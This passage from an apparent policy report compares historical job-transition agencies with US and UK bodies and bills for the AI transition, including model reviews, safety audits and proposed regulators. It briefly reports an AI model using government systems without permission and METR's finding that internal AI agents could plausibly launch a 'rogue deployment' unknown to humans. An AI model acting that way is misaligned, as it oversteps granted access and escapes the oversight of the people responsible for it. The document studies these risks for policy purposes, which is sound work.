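The 1974 Trade Act also loosened a rule, and certifications then rose from tens of thousands of workers to more than a million. But the Act also moved the decision to a different agency, and about half of the new certifications came in 1980, when car makers were laying off workers across the country. Approvals also changed sharply while the law stayed the same, rising after 1969 and collapsing in 1981. The wording of the 1974 Act probably widened the programme's reach, but only while officials read it generously, whereas a soldier's release score left officials nothing to interpret.

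Reaching more workers did not make the aid faster. In the late 1970s, workers typically waited more than a year for their first payment. Simple rules also leave people out. The European fund's threshold of 200 lost jobs usually excludes workers at small firms.

### Preparation before the shock

Officials had rules for settling contracts more than a year before Japan surrendered, and the British government published Bevin's scheme nine months before the first soldier left the army under it. But the agencies selling American surplus still lacked many of their regulations when Germany surrendered.

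Britain's failed plan of 1919 had also been in preparation for more than two years, and the Ministry of Reconstruction did little except prepare. Field Marshal Haig had warned how soldiers would react to the plan, but the Army Council overruled him. Bevin's officials could learn from the strikes of 1919, and American manufacturers remembered how badly the government had handled cancelled contracts after the First World War. The two best prepared programmes were both second attempts at the same job, so it is hard to tell how much good planning would have achieved the first time.

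### End dates

Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, followed 63 U.S. New Deal agencies created between 1933 and 1936. The eleven with a sunset clause lasted 21.6 years on average, against 29.8 years for the others, but the clause had no significant effect after controlling for other differences. The researchers suggest that a clause may even protect an agency, because opponents see little point in attacking one that will soon close. Relief agencies lasted about eight years on average, mostly because the poverty and unemployment they dealt with had eased.

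Other research suggests that end dates matter more. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve studies, two of which found that agencies with sunset clauses closed sooner. In Lewis's 2002 study, agencies created for a temporary purpose were more than three times as likely to close in any given year as others.

An end date seems useful when an office's job can be finished. The Treuhandanstalt closed on schedule, though it left some 3,500 firms for its successor to wind up. Imports kept displacing American workers after the aid program for them expired, so its end date mainly cut off people who would have qualified.

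### Funding without a yearly vote

Congress ended the Office of Technology Assessment by leaving it out of a spending bill. Yearly grants kept states from hiring permanent staff for trade aid. By contrast, base redevelopment authorities could fund themselves partly from rent, and the Treuhandanstalt could borrow.

Lewis found that agencies outside the president's normal budget review had about a 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20 percent for others. This supports independent funding less than it seems to, because an agency outside that review can still need money from Congress. Lewis counts the Office of Technology Assessment among the agencies outside the review.

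Independent funding also weakens control. The German parliament had little say over the Treuhandanstalt's spending, and the agency lost DM256 billion. Guaranteeing money for several years and requiring regular public accounts would partly avoid both problems, but none of these offices tried that arrangement.

### A strong sponsor or insulation from politics

Insulation means rules that limit a president's or minister's control over an agency, such as fixed terms for its leaders. Lewis argues that insulated American agencies last longer because their policies stay close to the middle of Congress, which changes more slowly than the presidency does. He had no measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed that they stay close to the middle. His earlier study found that agencies without such insulation faced about a 67 percent higher risk of closure once the presidency passed to a different party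 from the one that held it when they began.

The New Deal agencies followed a different pattern. Boin and colleagues found that being close to the president protected an agency for a little over four years, then made it more likely to close. Agencies run by boards were more likely to close for about the first six and a half years and less likely after that. A second way of measuring distance from the president gave nearly the opposite result, so these turning points are rough. Agencies were also at risk under the party that created them, since 83 percent of the New Deal agencies that closed did so under a Democratic president and Congress.

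Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of closure was highest about five years after an agency's creation. They argue that politicians need time to find out whether an agency works, and learn mostly from occasional bad news. Closing an agency is expensive at first, which may be why fewer closed when the government's deficit was high.

Many transition offices finish within five years, so a strong sponsor probably helps them more than insulation does. A sponsor can also get other agencies to cooperate, which fixed terms cannot do. Insulation suits offices whose work takes decades, such as foresight units, if it protects them from whoever can close them. The National Resources Planning Board had Roosevelt's support and the Office of Technology Assessment was outside any president's control, but Congress stopped funding both.

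Insulating an agency from politics also makes coordination harder. In the late 1930s Truman, then a senator, wanted an independent commission to regulate the waterways because he thought transport should be "no political football". As president he complained that transport policy was fragmented and wanted one department to run it.

Research from other countries does not settle whether distance from ministers protects an agency. Kuipers and colleagues found that studies disagree, partly because some count a change of name as a closure and others count only abolition. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, a study of Swedish agencies from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies to undo the insulation their predecessors built in.

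### Luck, easier problems and hindsight

A good economy explains much of placement offices' success in 1946, and a bad one explains some of trade aid's poor results in 2012. The state of the economy does not explain the differences within the four close comparisons. For example, jobs were plentiful soon after both of Britain's releases, but only the first set off strikes that forced the government to change its rule.

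A more serious rival explanation is that the successful offices had easier problems. Contractors and the government both wanted quick settlements. Soldiers usually leave a closing base with their families, so they do not compete for local work. An office given a problem like these will look well designed even if it isn't. Only changes made while the job stayed the same, such as Churchill's new rule or the reorganisations of surplus property, avoid this objection, and there are few of them.

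Historians also remember offices that did something striking and forget the ordinary ones. Someone who knows that an office succeeded may describe its goal as clear for that reason. Studies of every agency in a government avoid both problems, but they measure how long agencies lasted and seldom how well they worked, and the two can be very different. *The politics of agency death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and concluded that "politics trumps performance" in deciding which ones survive.

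### Offices that legislators wanted weak

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that American agencies are not designed to be effective. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the essay, summarizes his argument. The groups that win a new agency fear losing power later, so they tie it down with detailed rules that opponents will find hard to change but that also make it less effective. The losing groups still take part in the bargaining and push for structures that will hold the agency back. Presidents then add their own controls. Moe's examples include the federal workplace safety agency, which business groups burdened with fragmented arrangements.

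The 1962 trade law fits this account well. Congress tightened the eligibility test while negotiating the bill, and nobody qualified for seven years. The Ministry of Reconstruction fits in part, because the House of Lords narrowed its powers, but the government had never wanted it to be strong. The surplus property law fits less well. Its twenty aims came mostly from people who wanted the sales to help veterans, farmers or small firms, and presumably few of them wanted the sales to fail.

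If Moe is right, an office's weak design and poor results often both come from powerful groups opposing its work. Giving such an office one head and a simple rule might then achieve little, and legislators might refuse to do it. But some governments improved an office's design after it had started work, even though the opposing interests had changed little. Churchill replaced the release rule within weeks, though he first had to persuade a reluctant prime minister. The Tariff Commission began approving workers under the same law it had read strictly for seven years.

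## Bodies created or proposed for the AI transition

Nearly all the bodies that governments and private groups have created for the AI transition date from 2025 or 2026, so it is too early to judge them by their results, but not to compare their powers. In the United States, private groups do most of the new work on jobs and incomes, while federal officials have concentrated on the safety and security of AI models. Most of the strong powers exist only in bills that Congress has not passed.

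### Private groups working on jobs

Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican and former Speaker of the House, chair the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce. Two Washington research organisations host it, the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute and the liberal-leaning Urban Institute. The commissioners come from business, labour, universities and government. They plan to spend about a year writing "policy playbooks" for several ways AI might develop, partly to influence the platforms of the next presidential candidates.

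The commission is private and raises its money from foundations, companies and individuals. It can bring people together and publish advice, but no agency or legislature has to respond to it. By contrast, Congress set the questions for Johnson's automation commission in the 1960s, and a committee of cabinet secretaries advised it.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit founded by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, ran a task force with the chipmaker Nvidia on AI and work. Its final report came out in December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*, the task force found no sign of mass unemployment caused by AI, and mixed evidence on whether companies were hiring fewer early-career workers. It made 19 recommendations for government, industry, educators, unions and philanthropies to design or carry out within 12 to 24 months if possible.

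For workers, the task force proposed adjustment assistance specifically for AI, help with relocation, paid residencies for people entering a profession, portable training accounts and changes to unemployment insurance. An "AI Prosperity Fund" would pay for training and help companies keep staff. The money might come from existing workforce funds, the AI sector or other government revenue, but the task force named no amount or mechanism. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals.

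Other recommendations would give students and small businesses subsidised AI accounts and expand the National Science Foundation's AI computing centres. These may be good ideas, but they would also increase demand for Nvidia's chips, which is a reason to examine them more closely than the proposals on unemployment insurance.

RAISE US, a nonprofit launched in June 2026, is the only private group here with a large sum to spend. It reportedly has more than $500 million and is working with four states. Associated Press' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) describes its aim as helping people adapt and have jobs. At the roughly €4,000 a person that the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund has spent, $500 million would pay for one round of help for a little over 100,000 people, a small fraction of the 3.3 million long-tenured American workers displaced between 2023 and 2025. RAISE US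 could test programmes that states might later fund, but it could not replace a national programme. It has no authority over employers or state agencies, which can stop cooperating.

Equitable Growth published its own proposals in November 2026 as *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*. It accepts that nobody knows how quickly AI will displace workers or how many, but argues that this uncertainty does not excuse failing to enact policies that could help workers now. The SCSP task force took a similar view of the urgency, even though it found no mass unemployment. Both bodies can only make recommendations.

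### What governments do about AI and jobs

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The hub would work with the government's statistical agencies, publish regular analyses of AI's effect on jobs and plan for different scenarios. The Action Plan gave the hub no budget of its own and no basis in law.

The hub probably does not do this job, because in December 2026 the SCSP task force was still recommending that the Labor Department lead a partnership to combine government, state, business and education data on AI adoption, hiring and wages, with the Bureau of Labor Statistics running it. Estimates of basic figures also differ. The task force cited a May 2026 working paper that found about 45 percent of workers used generative AI, for 6.3 percent of all working hours. An August update from a survey tracking generative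 AI use put the shares at 40.5 and 5.3 percent.

The same plan told the Labor Department to use spare funds, where appropriate, to quickly retrain workers displaced by AI. This relies on existing programmes for displaced workers, for which eligibility does not depend on why someone lost a job.

Since March 2025, New York State's mass-layoff notice form has asked employers whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason for the layoffs. Employers who answer yes must name the technology. Companies with at least 50 full-time workers in the state must generally give notice 90 days before a mass layoff. Early in 2026, Bloomberg reported that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices since the change had answered yes.

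AI may still have caused layoffs. A company that says yes risks bad publicity, and its workers gain nothing from the answer. Under trade adjustment assistance, a finding that trade had caused layoffs entitled workers to benefits, so they and their unions had a reason to seek one. Managers may also not know how to answer when they cut staff to pay for new software or after sales fall.

Members of Congress have proposed similar disclosure rules nationwide. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The Great American AI Act, a draft law that members circulated in mid-2026, would also require disclosure of AI-related mass layoffs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft is unusual in covering both jobs and model safety,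 but its layoff disclosure rule would only produce information.

The British government announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026. The unit works across departments, tracks how AI affects employment and advises ministers on policy. It does not pay benefits or run job centres, and it cannot tell employers what to do.

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund can already help people who lose their jobs to AI, though its usual threshold of 200 lost jobs would exclude layoffs at many small firms that automate office work.

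### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an agreement with the White House in which they promised independent audits and "robust internal controls" over their most advanced models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes this as a continuation of self-regulation.

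President Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force in early October to coordinate federal AI policy. The name follows an executive order telling the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, though the legal definition stays the same for now. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

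Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. All four have other full-time jobs, and none runs a department responsible for employment. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and providers of critical infrastructure, but Trump did not name unions.

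No law establishes the force, so it has no powers or closing date set by Congress, and any president could end it with another announcement. Its influence comes from its access to Trump and from the agencies its leaders run. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can sue companies for deceiving the public, which might include breaking a public promise about safety. The force resembles Byrnes's wartime office in its closeness to the president, but Byrnes had given up his other post and could issue binding directives to agencies.

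In December the force and the companies agreed on deadlines (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

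These dates are useful because outsiders can check some of them. But the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors' findings. Each company will also choose its own auditor. Publicly traded companies do the same, but the law requires their audits and a public board inspects the auditors. AI safety audits have no equivalent oversight yet.

The Justice Department has created a task force that coordinates its criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. The task force can sue and prosecute under the department's existing powers, but only after someone appears to have broken a law.

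The administration may also have started to require more than the companies promised. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, describes an October 9 rule requiring AI companies to report and fix security incidents immediately. The White House acted after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had used government systems without permission. The Super Intelligence Force is to oversee the rule, but officials have not announced any penalties, so it is unclear what a company would risk by not reporting an incident.

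### Government access to new models

A separate arrangement lets the government examine models before public release. Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to act on the release of advanced models. Cameron (2026) explains in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that companies would give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release. The order described this as voluntary and stated that it did not create a licence.

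At the end of July the framework was nearly final, but Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that companies still did not know how the reviews would work, which models counted, or whether taking part was really optional. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes how the Commerce Department had already used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of one model at the government's request.

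The government can already stop a model under a law that Congress wrote to control exports. But officials have no settled test for using that power, and a company that loses access to its market for three weeks has little idea what it should have done differently.

The Commerce Department also has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models with companies' consent and advises on standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it in 2025 without needing a new law. The Great American AI Act would establish CAISI in statute, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but testing would still be voluntary.

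### Three bills for a regulator

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on the most advanced AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the Great American AI Act would have imposed a three-year suspension of state laws on model development. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

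| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards and power to block |
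| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |

The bills differ most in when the government steps in. Suppose a company has just trained a model and wants its own engineers to use it for a few months before selling it. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would need approval only to release the model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test it before the engineers started using it. The timing matters because a company can use a powerful model internally to design the next one, possibly without the public knowing.

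The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other resources the company puts into developing them. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to other people.

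Its weakness is that most measures would begin only 18 months after the bill became law, although the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once. If Congress passed it in July 2027, the delayed measures would start in January 2029. The sponsors released the outline only on November 19, 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

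Bipartisan support is still limited. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, in July, had three Republican sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte, who led it with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. Like the trade aid bill, any of these bills that has not passed by January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help the sponsors get hearings, but Trump could still veto a bill.

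Anthropic also drafted a bill and circulated it to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to The Next Web's October 2026 report *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model under the draft only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials did not have to do that before using export controls in June. This supports Hashim's argument that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, though court review would also protect companies from arbitrary decisions.

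### Britain's Cabinet committee

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Cabinet committees consist of ministers, and their decisions bind the whole government, so the new committee can settle disputes between departments, which Addison's Ministry of Reconstruction could not. The new committee has no power over companies unless Parliament passes a law, and a later prime minister can dissolve it.

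The AI Security Institute supplies much of the expertise. It tests models with companies' cooperation, and Burnham has offered its help to other countries. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the latest Budget added £500 million to be shared among testing advanced AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

Burnham also wants other countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would commit them to keeping AI under human control, being open about its risks, letting independent experts check developers, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. The compact would be an agreement between governments, with no new organisation to enforce it so far.

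The government has recently been concerned with security and human control. Burnham mentioned work only in saying that AI could help create good jobs. Security would also matter if AI put many people out of work, because they would depend on the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits. The department had just suffered a cyberattack that Burnham thought AI tools had probably made possible.

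### Who can do what

The table classifies each body by its strongest power. It includes the bill to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment and the bill to restart trade adjustment assistance, both of which would serve an AI transition among other purposes.

| Type of power | Exists or announced | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Raimondo–Ryan commission; SCSP–NVIDIA task force; Equitable Growth; AI Workforce Research Hub; UK AI and the Future of Work Unit; CAISI; UK AI Security Institute | Congressional Office of Technology |
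| Convening | Super Intelligence Force; departments running the model access framework | None |
| Orders | New York's Labor Department, which makes employers answer a question about automation; Justice Department task force, through the courts; Commerce Department, through export controls; UK Cabinet committee, over other departments | Regulator under the FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE AI Act |
| Money to pay out | RAISE US | AI Prosperity Fund; AI adjustment assistance; renewed trade adjustment assistance |
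| Ownership | None | None |

No body in the table has a mandate to own AI companies, or to take over and restructure firms that fail because of AI. The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but it did so to support American chip production.

No American or British body is responsible for compensating people specifically because AI displaced them, and no American agency now certifies that a group of workers lost their jobs to AI. Displaced Americans rely on state unemployment insurance and general job services. Nobody has a mandate to help towns that depend on office work or call centres convert their economies, as the Office of Local Defense Community Cooperation does for communities around military bases.

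The United States also lacks coordination on jobs. The Super Intelligence Force can bring departments together on model safety, but no official can order the Labor, Education and Commerce Departments to follow one plan for displaced workers. No one has to warn labour officials when a new model is likely to automate an occupation. The government may review a model up to 30 days before its release, but the departments that run those reviews deal with finance, defence and domestic security.

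## Which lessons carry over to transformative AI

The people who ran most of the earlier offices knew roughly when their transition would come, which industries it would hit, or what decision had caused it. Officials preparing for AI may know none of these things, and they also have to plan for dangers unrelated to jobs.

### How AI resembles and differs from earlier transitions

In the 1960s, unemployment fell before the automation commission had reported. People again fear job losses that have not shown up in the unemployment rate. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of adults in recent polls feared that AI would cost jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put unemployment at 4.1 percent in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The 1960s precedent is only partly reassuring, because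 the machines of that time could do particular tasks, while AI developers now hope to automate most kinds of work.

AI is improving fast, but workplaces are adopting it gradually. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought this was probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, though the share is above 60 percent in computing and publishing. Brookings attributes the delay mainly to the difficulty of changing how organisations work. Labour law and union contracts have played little part, so the delay could end quickly if companies learn to reorganise faster.

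Offices preparing for transformative AI also have no clear event or date to plan around. Wartime planners could prepare for surrender, and the Year 2000 council knew its deadline to the minute, but forecasts of AI keep changing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts milestones such as an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in August, changed the group's dates only slightly. By November the group had moved them much earlier, and everyone who wrote the new forecast thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed its development. An office that waits for an agreed starting date may therefore start too late.

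AI could affect many occupations everywhere at once, whereas a mine or naval base closes in one place. In *I was a government official in the 1990s*, Flynn (2026), who worked at the Labor Department, expects AI to move faster and reach many more industries than the loss of manufacturing jobs to trade, which took many years and devastated particular communities. Flynn still expects some regions to suffer more than others. Free land helped towns near closed bases, but it would do little for accountants spread across the country.

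The cause of a layoff will often be hard to prove. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives 75,321 cuts for November and 692,510 for the year so far, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, reports that employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts and 142,393 of the year's. The November figure for AI was more than 16 times October's. AI cannot have changed that much in a month, so the count must depend heavily on what a few large companies choose to announce.

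Companies may exaggerate AI's role in layoffs to impress investors or to hide earlier over-hiring. But by early 2026 no company had cited automation as a reason on New York's layoff notice form. AI can also reduce employment without layoffs, and officials who investigate only layoffs would miss the graduates who are never hired. Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and it could do much of that by not replacing people who leave.

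The veterans of 1945 moved into an economy with enormous pent-up demand. Workers displaced by AI may have no growing sector to move into. Anthropic (2026) warns that AI could become a general substitute for human labour. Forecasters disagree, and Sperling's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* lists Goldman Sachs's Jan Hatzius and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt among those who expect AI to add jobs overall. Brookings points to shortages of nurses and building workers. Those occupations could absorb some displaced workers for now, though probably only after long training.

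Private companies also hold most of the important knowledge, including about dangers beyond lost jobs. METR gained access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The managers of the Treuhandanstalt's firms also knew more about those firms than Berlin did, but the Treuhandanstalt owned the firms and could dismiss the managers.

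### If 1 or 5 percent of workers lost their jobs

The American trade programme approved nearly 700,000 workers in 1980, its record year. About 160 million Americans now have jobs. The table compares the programme with two possible years of AI job losses. The last column uses the petitions that were still waiting when the Labor Department counted them in March 2025. They covered about 168 workers each.

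| Share of workers losing jobs to AI in a year | Workers | Compared with the record year | Petitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 million | 2.3 times | About 9,500 |
| 5 percent | 8 million | 11 times | About 48,000 |

If each investigator closed one petition a week for 50 weeks, the department would need about 190 investigators for the lower figure and 950 for the higher one. These numbers are rough. The work would probably take longer than it did for imports, because customs records can show whether imports rose, but no comparable records show what AI did inside a firm.

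Employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November, about a fifth of the programme's annual record, and some of those cuts may never happen. The pace of job losses matters as much as the total. Flynn cites an estimate that AI could eliminate 11 million American jobs. Spread over ten years, those losses would be 1.6 times the record each year, but over two years they would be almost eight times.

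### Three ways of deciding who gets help

Case-by-case certification would struggle at 1 percent and almost certainly fail at 5 percent. Certification also relied heavily on unions. Fewer than 6 percent of private-sector workers now belong to one, and Brookings found that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionised. Some recent proposals would still make aid depend on why a worker lost their job. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, recommends "AI transition insurance" for job losses directly related to automation. Unless the law presumed that automation was the cause, someone would have to rule on each loss.

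Automatic eligibility would remove most of that work. Equitable Growth suggests listing occupations or industries at high risk, so that anyone laid off from one qualifies at once, and limiting the number of days between layoff and approval. Officials could check a job title against payroll records in minutes, much as the British army could calculate a soldier's release score. The list would be hard to write, though. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of a subsidy for radiologists who turn out not to need it. Lobbyists would also try to get their occupations listed, and the list would be hard to keep current if models changed every few months.

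General unemployment insurance pays laid-off workers without requiring proof that AI caused the layoff, and every state already has an office that runs it. But Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes a weak system. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, and some for only 12. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages. Most new graduates and self-employed people cannot claim at all. A federal scheme is meant to extend benefits when unemployment rises, but its triggers work so badly that Congress has had to pass temporary extensions nine times.

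In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for unemployment benefits. If 8 million people lost their jobs to AI and applied at that rate, about 6 million would get no benefits. Workers dismissed in large layoffs probably apply more often, but a general programme could easily have the same low reach as the trade programme.

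Even so, general insurance is the only one of the three that could pay millions of people without officials first having to determine why they had lost their jobs or predict which occupations AI would affect. But it pays for a limited time and is designed for people who can find another job. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu 2025) recommends insurance if AI raises unemployment only briefly, and an income guarantee if large-scale joblessness persists.

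Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, rejects the second half of that answer. His *On AI* (2026) argues that universal payouts were designed to cope with permanently higher joblessness, when the government should be aiming for full employment. The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) calls for a mass federal employment programme funded by taxes on AI. The automation commission proposed 500,000 public service jobs in 1966. Employing everyone in the 5 percent example would take 16 times as many, and someone would have to organise the work, which paying benefits doesn't require.

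### Which features transfer

The features that seemed to help earlier offices do not all transfer, and some suit job losses better than safety.

| Feature | For job loss | For safety |
|---|---|---|
| One measurable goal | Transfers: days from layoff to first payment | Needs changing: nobody can count disasters avoided |
| Power over other agencies | Transfers: public agencies hold the money and run the job centres | Fails alone: companies make the main decisions |
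| A single head | Transfers: payments need quick decisions | Needs changing: one person can order a halt, but courts should review it |
| Existing services | Transfers, if state offices modernise | Needs changing: public testers need access to private models |
| Simple eligibility rules | Transfers: pay for the loss, whatever the cause | Needs changing: a fixed rule for which models count would soon be out of date |
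| Preparation | Transfers: write rules and software before claims surge | Transfers: some harm may be irreversible |
| An end date | Needs changing: end extra help when unemployment falls | Fails: the danger lasts as long as companies build stronger models |
| Funding without a yearly vote | Transfers: spending has to rise with claims | Transfers, with regular public accounts |
| A strong sponsor | Transfers, at least at first | Needs changing: the work must outlast a friendly president |

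A safety office would be tempted to judge its work by what it can count, such as completed audits. Congress was misled about the Minerals Management Service in the same way, by its revenue from leases. An office that counted published risk reports would have recorded the one Anthropic published in February as a success, but METR (2026) reviewed that report and found that the evidence, including a small staff survey, did not adequately support the conclusion.

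Equitable Growth's history also suggests that help can come from outside government. In the 1960s some unions and employers set up automation funds, and the one at the meatpacker Armour & Company improved its mix of relocation and retraining after early failures. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) proposes letting unions run a new system of jobless benefits and retraining. This could help people who would never approach a state office, but unions would have to build the capacity to do this in industries where they now have few members.

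### What a director could do about a private laboratory

Suppose Congress gave an AI director the powers that the 1944 Act gave the head of the reconversion office. A company has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and its engineers are using it to design the next one. The Commerce Department wants to restrict the model, but the Pentagon wants to keep using it.

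The director could settle the dispute between the departments and, if Commerce won, tell it to use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026. Other agencies could stop buying from the company, and the Justice Department could investigate whether it had broken any laws. But the 1944 Act allowed only orders that relied on powers the government already had. Without a new law, the director probably could not make the company stop training, hand over its test results or admit an inspector. Export controls would also be a weaker threat against a model the company did not plan to sell. The reconversion office faced a similar limit when it could not order steelworkers back to work.

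The same director could do more about jobs, though employers would still decide whom to dismiss. The Labor, Education and Commerce Departments would have to follow one plan, and the agencies that examine models before release would have to warn labour officials about what was coming.

In both cases, a public office would still have trouble getting information from companies. Protection from lawsuits helped companies share information about the Year 2000 problem, but it would not be enough for AI, because companies also fear helping their rivals. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up other developers. A public office would need a legal right to see such evidence and a duty to keep it secret.

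### Whether to create a dedicated office

Supporters of a new office can point to Byrnes's 1944 ruling in the dispute between Nelson and the Army. An AI transition would produce many similar disputes, for instance over whether to delay a profitable model that might eliminate jobs. An office also takes time to build, as the Surplus Property Board's slow start showed. Manning (2025) recommends preparing rapid-response plans and designing an automation assistance programme that could expand as job losses rise.

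The record also counts against such an office. Its power would depend on the president's support, as the reconversion directors found under Truman. If it handled both jobs and safety, it might tolerate a dangerous model that was creating work, or neglect unemployment because a safety scare took up all its time. A small office to settle disputes between departments and a separate regulator with legal power over companies would avoid these problems. Even then, a president could use control over AI companies to reward friends, which is a good reason for court review and public accounts.

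Others, including Equitable Growth, would put most of the effort into stronger universal programmes, which need no special office. These would protect people whose jobs nobody thought were at risk, and would be useful even if AI displaced few people. The main objection is still that Congress prefers to pay for narrower groups. Universal insurance also does nothing about dangerous models and, as Equitable Growth says, cannot retrain people.

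Brookings recommends combining four kinds of measures: brakes, which slow automation; steers, which influence what employers and workers choose; buffers, such as insurance; and shifts, such as a shorter working week. States have begun with brakes. In 2025, for example, Illinois barred AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals. Buying time has a good record, since communities near military bases had about six years to prepare for closures. Combining measures also suits an unpredictable future, because a state can drop one that fails.

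However, brakes may protect the occupations with the most political influence and keep prices high for everyone who uses their services. A long list of measures also leaves open who should choose among them when they conflict. Brookings acknowledges that governments often deliver existing programmes poorly, which makes a plan with many parts harder to carry out.

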